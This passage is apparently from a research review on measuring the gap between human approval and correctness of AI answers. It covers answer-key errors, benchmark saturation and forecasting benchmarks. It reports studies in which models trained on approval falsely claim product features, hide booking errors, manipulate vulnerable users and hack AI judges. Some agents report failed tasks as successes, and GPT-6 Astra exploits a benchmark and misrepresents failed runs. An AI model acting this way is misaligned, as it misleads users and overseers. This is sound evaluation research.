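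During training, a larger language model played the customers. When a Llama 2 assistant was rewarded for their satisfaction at the end of the chat, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the outcome score fell to −0.71. Assistants trained this way falsely claimed that products had certain features. Liang and colleagues trained another version on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning what they had bought. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the outcome score was higher, at 0.18.

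The team then had 200 people shop with two versions of a Llama 3 assistant:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. But the participants didn't try the assistant as it was before training, so the evidence that the gap widened during training comes from simulated customers. Satisfaction is also a broader judgement than whether an answer is correct. Shoppers had no way of checking what the assistant told them, so the experiment shows what can happen when approval depends entirely on trust.

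A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the training on immediate satisfaction had changed. When the cheapest product lacked the requested feature, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after the training. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. An AI judge classified the replies. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had deteriorated less than its statements, so the training seems mainly to have weakened the link between what the model could work out and what it told customers.

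### Persuasion without many more falsehoods

Effects were smaller or less consistent in other experiments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so a model can evidently become more appealing without becoming much less truthful. In social media posts, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama but raised it from 1.66% to 4.79% for another model, Qwen.

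In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used real people's changes of opinion in 56,283 political conversations to train a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, but models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average. Across the study, methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

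The researchers had told these models to persuade people, so the result is weak evidence about assistants whose job is to answer questions. The same applies to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). In that study, training that rewarded only a change in the listener's belief raised invented claims from about one per game to more than six when the listener was stubborn.

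### AI judges in place of people

Experiments with AI judges can't measure the gap between human approval and correctness, but they make it easy to compare training a model on approval with training the same model on correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Accuracy rose from just under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The same model reached 77% when trained on the answer key. Training on approval can therefore improve a model for a while and then make it worse, and a developer without an answer key can't easily tell when to stop.

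Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar experiment with much smaller models and school mathematics. During training with one judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. But even the stronger judge accepted about 47% of wrong answers late in training, up from 16% at the start.

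Wang's control also supports the main point of the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one. The smaller model's flat accuracy under an AI judge therefore isn't evidence that the judge's approval diverted training from the truth, because the model might not have improved under any reward.

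### Annotators and users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame feedback from users, not from annotators, for cases where deployed systems learned to mislead people. Developers pay annotators to judge answers under set instructions, and can give them evidence and check their work. Users judge answers to their own questions, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that user ratings tempt developers because they are free, keep coming, and reflect the satisfaction that companies want to increase. But users may reward flattery, rate an answer before they know its consequences, or fail to see what the system has done.

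Williams and colleagues tested these weaknesses with simulated users. In one set-up, an assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded. An annotator with access to the tool's output could have seen that this was false.

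The distinction between user feedback and paid annotation isn't always sharp. The Arena votes that Wen and colleagues used came from visitors judging answers to their own questions, so they are closer to user feedback. Users have an advantage over annotators because they often find out later whether the advice was good. In the shopping experiment, that knowledge lowered the misleading assistant's average rating by more than a point. Whether user feedback rewards misleading answers therefore depends partly on when the developer collects it.

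Harm to a small group of users would be especially hard to measure. In another test by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, but still treated the others appropriately. Suppose a model likewise learned to mislead only 2% of raters, and their false approval rate rose from 40% to 100%. The overall rate would rise only from 40% to 41.2%, and detecting that change would take about 26,000 wrong answers per release.

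## How are verified answer sets built and kept hard enough?

To calculate a false approval rate, evaluators have to know which answers are wrong. QuALITY determined this by giving readers unlimited time with each story. Other tasks need other methods, and every method leaves something unchecked. The questions also have to stay hard, because raters have almost no errors to judge when a model gets nearly everything right.

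### Ways to establish an answer

When no instrument can settle a question, evaluators turn to people who know more or have more time than the raters under study. If several untimed experts independently reach the same answer, it probably isn't one person's slip, but they can still share a mistake, such as one from a textbook they all used.

Program tests check code by running it instead of relying on opinion. A program that passes has produced the right output for every input tried, but it may fail on other inputs, and it may be insecure or unreadable. The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), are broken. If no correct program could pass a broken task's tests, a flawless programmer would score about 70%. The programs marked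 wrong would all be correct, so raters who approved them would seem to have a false approval rate of 100%.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. This rules out gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so somebody still has to read the definitions. In November, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. The difference between the two versions matters for measuring approval, because a rater who reads a written proof is judging a text that the checker never processed.

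Some answers are already on record, such as a biopsy result or a customer's account balance. Such records don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answer, but they can be outdated or contain clerical errors, and a question can misdescribe what they contain. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 200 items from TabFact, which asks whether a statement agrees with a table. They discarded 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. (Questions about future events get their records later, which brings problems of its own.)

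Evaluators can test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task called for. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent that promises a refund succeeds only if the database contains the refund. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent followed the correct procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks or fabricated messages, in 27–78% of recorded successes on an earlier version of the benchmark. Agents can also exploit the environment itself. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break a board-game benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI.

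### GPQA, a test that web searches can't settle

Rein, Hou and colleagues built *GPQA* (2023) for research on scalable oversight. They asked people with or pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option questions in their own fields. Another expert in the same field answered each question, read the writer's explanation and suggested changes. The writer then revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it, with unlimited time and full use of the web except for AI assistants. Writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

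The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. The non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, nine percentage points better than guessing.

The low non-expert score makes GPQA useful for studying approval, because raters without the right training can't simply look up whether an answer is correct. However, for about a quarter of the questions, an expert disagreed with the answer key and did not afterwards recognise a clear mistake of their own. Some of those experts were probably still wrong, but some of the answer keys may have been wrong too. Most developers therefore report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

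GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test was released. In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues listed five well-known mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests, and GPQA was the only one on which no model had passed 90%. By the end of that year, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% on GPQA's Diamond subset. That score leaves 16 wrong answers for raters to judge, and the stronger models of late 2026 presumably leave fewer.

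### Errors in the key

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to build "platinum" benchmarks so free of errors that a perfect model would score 100%. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. When only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. They discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a word problem that begins with ten cow stalls and ends with twenty.

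In the 14 text-only benchmarks, reviewers discarded 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 answer keys, so bad questions were about 12 times as common as wrong keys. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found 26 bad questions and one wrong key. These counts are minimums because nobody inspected a question if every model's answer matched the key, even when the key was wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faults in the test caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Other failures were real. For example, one question describes someone stirring coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and most models failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

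An ambiguous question distorts the false approval rate in much the same way as a wrong answer key. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model that picks the one its writer didn't intend is marked wrong, while a rater who reads the question the same way as the model approves the answer. Strict scoring can have a similar effect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can count a right answer as wrong because of its wording.

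As noted earlier, this distortion grows as models improve. Let k be the share of a model's right answers that evaluators mark wrong because of a faulty key. If none of the model's real mistakes happens to match a faulty key, then

measured f = [(1 − c)·f + c·k·h] / [(1 − c) + c·k]

Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong and that raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

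| True correctness rate | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Approved answers among both | Measured false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 220 | 42% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 76 | 52% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 47 | 68% |

For the model that is right 90% of the time, errors in the answer key raise the measured false approval rate from 40% to 52%. They also lower its measured correctness rate to 85.5%, which adds 4.5 points to its approval–correctness gap. As a model's true accuracy approaches 100%, its measured false approval rate approaches h, because nearly all the answers marked wrong are actually right.

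Evaluators don't have to recheck the whole key, because all of this distortion comes from answers marked wrong. For the 90% model, an expert can review 145 answers instead of 1,000. The expert shouldn't know which release produced an answer or whether raters approved it. A smaller bias will remain, because answers that match a mistake in the key are still marked correct. This could favour a model that memorised the key from its training data.

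Reviewers can also use agreement among models to decide which answer keys to check. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, to 12 models from three companies. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), 63 of the 69 disputed keys were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Models are evidently good at finding suspect keys, but an independent reviewer should make the final decision so that the models being tested don't determine the answers they are graded against.

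### Running out of wrong answers

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Approval studies have a problem even before that point, because they need hundreds of wrong answers. The announcement of OpenAI's recent model *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A score of 100% leaves no wrong answers from which to calculate a false approval rate. At 98%, a study would need 19,250 questions to collect the 385 wrong answers required to detect a rise in that rate from 40% to 50%.

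Writing that many good questions is rarely practical. A model with Gemini 3 Pro's score would have to answer about 4,750 questions of Diamond quality to get 385 wrong. Rein and colleagues started with 546 questions to get 198 for Diamond, so at that rate someone would have to write about 13,000 questions for the larger set. If three non-experts spent half an hour on each, their work alone would take almost 20,000 hours.

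### Keeping a set hard

Evaluators can write more questions than the first round needs and hold the rest in reserve. They should assign questions to rounds at random, so that the reserve is as hard as the questions it will replace. But each reserve question costs as much to produce as one in use, and the reserve may become too easy for newer models before anyone needs it.

Choosing questions that separate strong models from weak ones makes better use of a limited budget. A simple measure of how well a question does this is the share of strong models that get it right minus the share of weak models that do. The result is zero if every model succeeds or every model fails. A negative value is a reason to check the answer key, because the strong models may have lost marks for correct answers.

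However, selecting questions by whether a model got them wrong can bias comparisons between releases. Suppose releases A and B are equally good, and evaluators keep only the questions that A got wrong. A's recorded score on the new set is zero, while B gets some of the questions right, so B looks better. If A answered again, it would probably get some right too, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using models outside the comparison to select questions, but they still can't treat scores on those questions as typical of ordinary use.

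Private questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data. Reused questions carry a higher risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some material from earlier benchmarks. However, outsiders can't find errors in a private answer key, and private questions can still leak because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Outside review can be difficult in any case. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks in a later batch, Epoch verified one, graded three as flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

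Under scheduled renewal, evaluators replace some of the questions each round and keep the rest as anchors. Suppose raters approve 40% of release A's wrong answers to the old questions and 52% of release B's wrong answers to new ones. The 12-point rise could come from the release or from the questions. If A also answers the new questions and raters approve 47% of its wrong answers, seven of the 12 points come from the questions and five from the release. The extra ratings cost money, and the method works only while A is still available to answer new questions. The anchor questions may also leak over time. One sign of a leak is that a new release does much better on them than on fresh questions that were equally hard for older models.

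### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A short final answer can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4.

In one study, a small model trained on mathematics with rewards for correct final answers made 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but with valid reasoning on only 27%. In some solutions, it divided by an unknown without checking that it wasn't zero, or inferred a general rule from a few cases. Others contained "miracle steps", in which the right answer appeared without any derivation.

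Memorisation may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Rewarding sound reasoning raised the share of problems solved with valid reasoning from 27% to 63%.

Larger models also reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 problems that the small model had solved only by invalid reasoning. The reasoning was invalid in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both models date from 2025. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, because the team chose these problems as likely to produce such errors.

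An answer key that contains only final answers can penalize careful raters when a solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. If a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, a careful rater's rejection counts as an error, while a careless rater who reads only the last line gets credit for a correct verdict. Evaluators should therefore tell raters whether to judge the final answer or the whole solution, and verify the same thing themselves. Checking whole solutions takes more work because a person or a validated procedure has to examine the reasoning.

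### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's closing message can also contradict the answer key. Advani analysed 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models and found 1,730 failed runs. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed it had completed the task, for instance by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. In 44%, it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over to a person, and the rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages using word patterns, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

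The share of failures that an agent reports as successes works like a false approval rate for a customer who believes whatever the agent writes. It ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write arguments that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Two agents that fail equally often can therefore mislead very different numbers of customers. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show how many customers would have noticed the failures.

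In the airline and retail tasks, agents reported almost half of their failures as successes, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customers could check the state of their devices themselves, which may have discouraged false reports. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only the telecom tasks let customers make such checks, and those tasks produced just 15 false reports.

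The problem also occurs outside customer service. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, shopping and payment apps, older models recorded success in 76% of the failed runs that Advani analysed. This figure excludes agents that always recorded success and runs that ended without a verdict.

AI judges couldn't replace the database check. The best judge had an AUC of 0.64 at separating true from false successes on tau2-bench, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Access to the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs did better, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. People reviewing the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the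 best judge.

### Work that no key fully covers

Even a perfect answer key covers only what its writers thought to check. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and people grade the results. The score is the share of the requirements a human employee would have to meet that the model's work meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that even 65% is a failing grade, because a manager would reject the work or send it back.

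In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking only the calculations against an answer key might not have revealed this mistake.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 65%. Epoch tested their successors in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A top benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee work that Epoch's staff would accept.

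The evidence is limited, though, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, and graders' tastes may have affected the scores. Comparisons between rounds also need care. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and dropping a task that a model does well lowers the model's average even if its work hasn't changed.

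Tests like Epoch's are rare. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The Remote Labor Index is an exception, consisting of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the evaluators' approval is the only measure of success. If an agent learned to produce work that merely looked professional, its score would rise, and no separate correctness rate would reveal the problem.

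## Can questions that resolve after a model's release supply the ground truth?

Future events can supply ground truth that models haven't memorised and raters haven't looked up. Evaluators fix the model's version, ask the model about events that haven't happened yet, and store its answers, which raters judge straight away. Once an event happens or its deadline passes, evaluators check the answers against the outcome. But an answer about the future is usually a probability, and a single outcome seldom shows whether a probability was right.

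### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a public test of this kind called ForecastBench. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that collects questions every night. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Dataset questions come from templates and regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

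Every two weeks the system draws a new set from this stock. The sets originally held 1,000 questions. They now hold 250 of each kind, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The system draws each set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people, but teams with AI models get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. A market question requires one probability, while a dataset question can require eight, for dates from a week to ten years away.

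The system looks for outcomes every night and scores each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability (not the false approval rate, as elsewhere), and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Like the squared payment rule for raters' confidence, the score is strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the crowd's latest estimate. A study of approval should wait for the real outcome, because the crowd's estimate is also a human judgement.

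Since March 2026 the leaderboard has displayed the Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues soon withdrew the claim. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected index of 58 if they forecast 70%, and 70 if they forecast 100%. Evaluators who reward forecasters should therefore use the Brier score itself.

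### Models have caught up with expert forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Tests against the superforecasters' accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. By August, Cassi AI's system led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index.

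The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a single past round of human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

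Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. On 1 December 2026, Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Two years earlier, the professionals' lead was 11.3 points.

These results mostly concern systems rather than single models. Cassi's pipeline writes sub-questions, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. In November, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models were about six months behind such specialised systems. Even so, most raters would now be judging forecasters better than themselves. The typical member of the public had dropped from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench by October 2025, according to Metaculus'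 *AI forecasting in 2026*.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. The expected Brier scores of two forecasts are:

- forecast of 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- forecast of 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

The accurate forecast of 0.7 has the better average score, but the exaggerated forecast of 0.9 scores better seven times out of ten. Lower scores are better. When the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.01 and 0.7 scores 0.09. When it doesn't, 0.9 scores 0.81 and 0.7 scores 0.49.

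Evaluators need many such events to tell the two forecasters apart. The difference between their scores averages 0.04, with a variance of 0.0336. With the same 5% false-alarm limit and 80% power as before, evaluators need 7.85 × 0.0336 / 0.04², or about 165 questions. Telling a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.8 takes about 660. The questions also have to be independent, which rules out counting ten questions about the same election as ten separate ones.

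Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that nobody observes the true probability of an event, only whether it occurred. This makes the error rates used so far for questions with fixed answers misleading for forecasts. Suppose a perfect forecasting model faces 100 events that each have a true chance of 0.7. It predicts that every one will happen and is right about 70 times. A rater who knew the true chances would approve all 100 predictions. The rater would have a false approval rate of 100% and the model a gap of about 30 points, although neither had made a mistake.

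For forecasts, evaluators should compare average approval with average Brier scores over the same large set of questions. If approval rises from one release to the next while the Brier score stays flat, the newer forecasts have become more appealing but no more accurate. The two measures have different units, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

If raters gave their own probability before and after reading the model's forecast and reasoning, approval and correctness could be measured on the same scale. Suppose an event's true chance is 60%, and a persuasive rationale moves a rater from 50% to 80%. The rater has moved in the right direction but too far, and their expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.28. Across many questions, the change in Brier score would show whether a release's explanations make people more accurate or only more confident.

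Some forecasting mistakes can be identified without knowing the outcome. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. A rater who approves two contradictory forecasts has approved at least one mistake.

### How answers leak in

Waiting for the event prevents a model from memorising the outcome, but a developer may still replace the model behind a product name without notice, so that some answers come from one version and some from another. Evaluators should collect and store a round's answers within a short period, recording the time and exact version of each, so that later changes to the model don't affect them.

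Live search is legitimate as long as the models' answers are collected before the event. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had AI models with web search estimate American economic statistics every hour before publication. When the models continued for five days after publication, their estimates jumped to the official figure.

A model can also copy the crowd's forecast, and ForecastBench makes this easy by showing a recent market price with each market question. Dominus calculated that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A respectable score may therefore reflect little independent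 judgement. Raters can look up prices too, and may approve a forecast because it agrees with the market. Questions without a public price are better for studying persuasive reasoning.

Tests on past events, often called backtests, avoid the wait for questions to resolve, but the model may have memorised the outcomes. To prevent this, evaluators try to use only events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Karger and colleagues warn that published cutoffs can be inaccurate and that later stages of training may add newer facts. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably help.

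Ma and colleagues tested 27 model configurations on 300 past questions, with a search tool that returned only pages from before each event. Date filters can let through pages that were updated later, so a second program, which did not see the question, checked every result for newer information. An audit found newer information in 1.37% of the remaining results. This rate is low, but it covers only what the models retrieved. The researchers had to rely on the models' disclosed cutoffs to account for what the models remembered.

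The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, and treats a drop afterwards as a sign of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar comparison on five leading models, but used only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which an auditor would have read as leakage. This is probably because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale.

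Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the test includes. They propose two remedies:

- **A known cutoff.** Honest performance should change gradually over time, so a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff points to leakage.
- **A clean control model.** A model with an earlier cutoff can't have seen the outcomes. If its knowledge ages in the same way, the change in its scores shows how much of the tested model's change is due to staleness.

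The methods detected the leak when tested on pairs of models in which one had been deliberately trained on leaked information. Among leading models, they detected one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models looked suspicious on the simple comparison but showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested. The methods can still miss a small leak, and even a small leak can substantially improve a model's score. If a vague memory moves a forecast from 0.3 to 0.65 for an event that did happen, the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would give.

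None of these methods works on people. A search tool can hide last year's news from a model, but a rater who remembers who won an election can't judge a forecast of it as if the result were still unknown. Backtests are therefore more useful for measuring accuracy than approval.

### Linking rounds with different questions

A forecasting question can't be reused once its event has happened, so each release is tested on questions that its predecessors were never given. If a new release has a better Brier score in autumn than its predecessor had in spring, the reason may be that the autumn events were easier to predict.

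As with renewed answer sets, the most direct solution is to run the older model again on the new questions. Karger and colleagues include a standard set of models in each round for this purpose. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, which use different models but share a prompt that has barely changed since 2024. Rerunning has its own bias, though, because the older model's knowledge is more out of date for the new questions than it was for the earlier ones. Giving both models the same summary of recent news should reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

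Rerunning the older model is close to essential for measuring approval. Forecasts stored in the spring can't serve as anchor items in autumn, because raters may by then know how the events turned out. Raters should judge new forecasts from both releases about the same events, unlabelled and mixed in one session as before.

When an old model is no longer available, a human baseline can link the accuracy scores. Wilson gives the bot team's average score per question against the Metaculus professionals for six seasons, with zero meaning equal accuracy:

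| Season | Bots relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so copying can't explain the recent improvement. But the professionals answer only about a hundred questions a season, and the early scores are noisy. Metaculus considers it plausible that the bots' true level was about −15 from late 2024 to mid-2025, although they seem to have got much worse over that period. The change from spring to summer 2026 is not statistically significant (p = 0.784). The baseline may also move if the professionals improve or start to rely on AI.

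A market price is an easier baseline to obtain because every market question has one. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. That difference is fixed, but the published index also depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Evaluators should use the difference from the market rather than the index for comparisons over time.

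### Questions with faster answers

Developers may release a model's successor before many forecasts resolve. Questions with short deadlines help. For example, Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes MiniBench, a small tournament that runs every two weeks.

Economic statistics are published on dates announced in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested four models' estimates of sixteen American indicators, including inflation and unemployment, over six months. They scored the estimates by how well those estimates would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each announcement. GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and three tests found no evidence that the models had copied the experts. However, an approval study would have too few questions, because sixteen indicators, most of them monthly, give fewer than 200 first releases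 a year, and many of the indicators move together.

Unlike a forecast, an answer to a new contest problem is either right or wrong, so the ordinary false approval rate applies. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) names LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as tests that collect recently published questions and programming problems. It also cautions that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a test is uncontaminated. A new problem may closely resemble an old one. Contestants also often post solutions within hours, so models and raters both have to finish early.

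Simulations can even let researchers estimate the true probability of an event. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well AI predicts the effects of a decision. Researchers can replay the same saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs. If an event occurs in 70% of many replays, they can see that a forecast of 0.9 was about 0.2 too high, without collecting 165 separate questions. How far these results apply to real events is uncertain.

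### Ratings before the outcome

No published study seems to have had people rate forecasts from successive model releases before the events resolved. ForecastBench publishes forecasts, rationales and accuracy for both people and models, but the people it surveys make their own forecasts rather than judge a model's. Metaculus also compares accuracy, but not how convincing the bots' explanations are.

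The missing ratings matter because a rationale can read well and still be unsound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's steps may look coherent without supporting its conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect while the outcome is unknown, as it is when raters judge a forecast. A modest first study could have three raters each judge forecasts from two releases on 165 questions, which would require 990 ratings. With that many questions, the study could detect a difference in accuracy as large as the one between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9, but would probably miss a smaller one.

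## How well can people spot wrong or deceptive answers?

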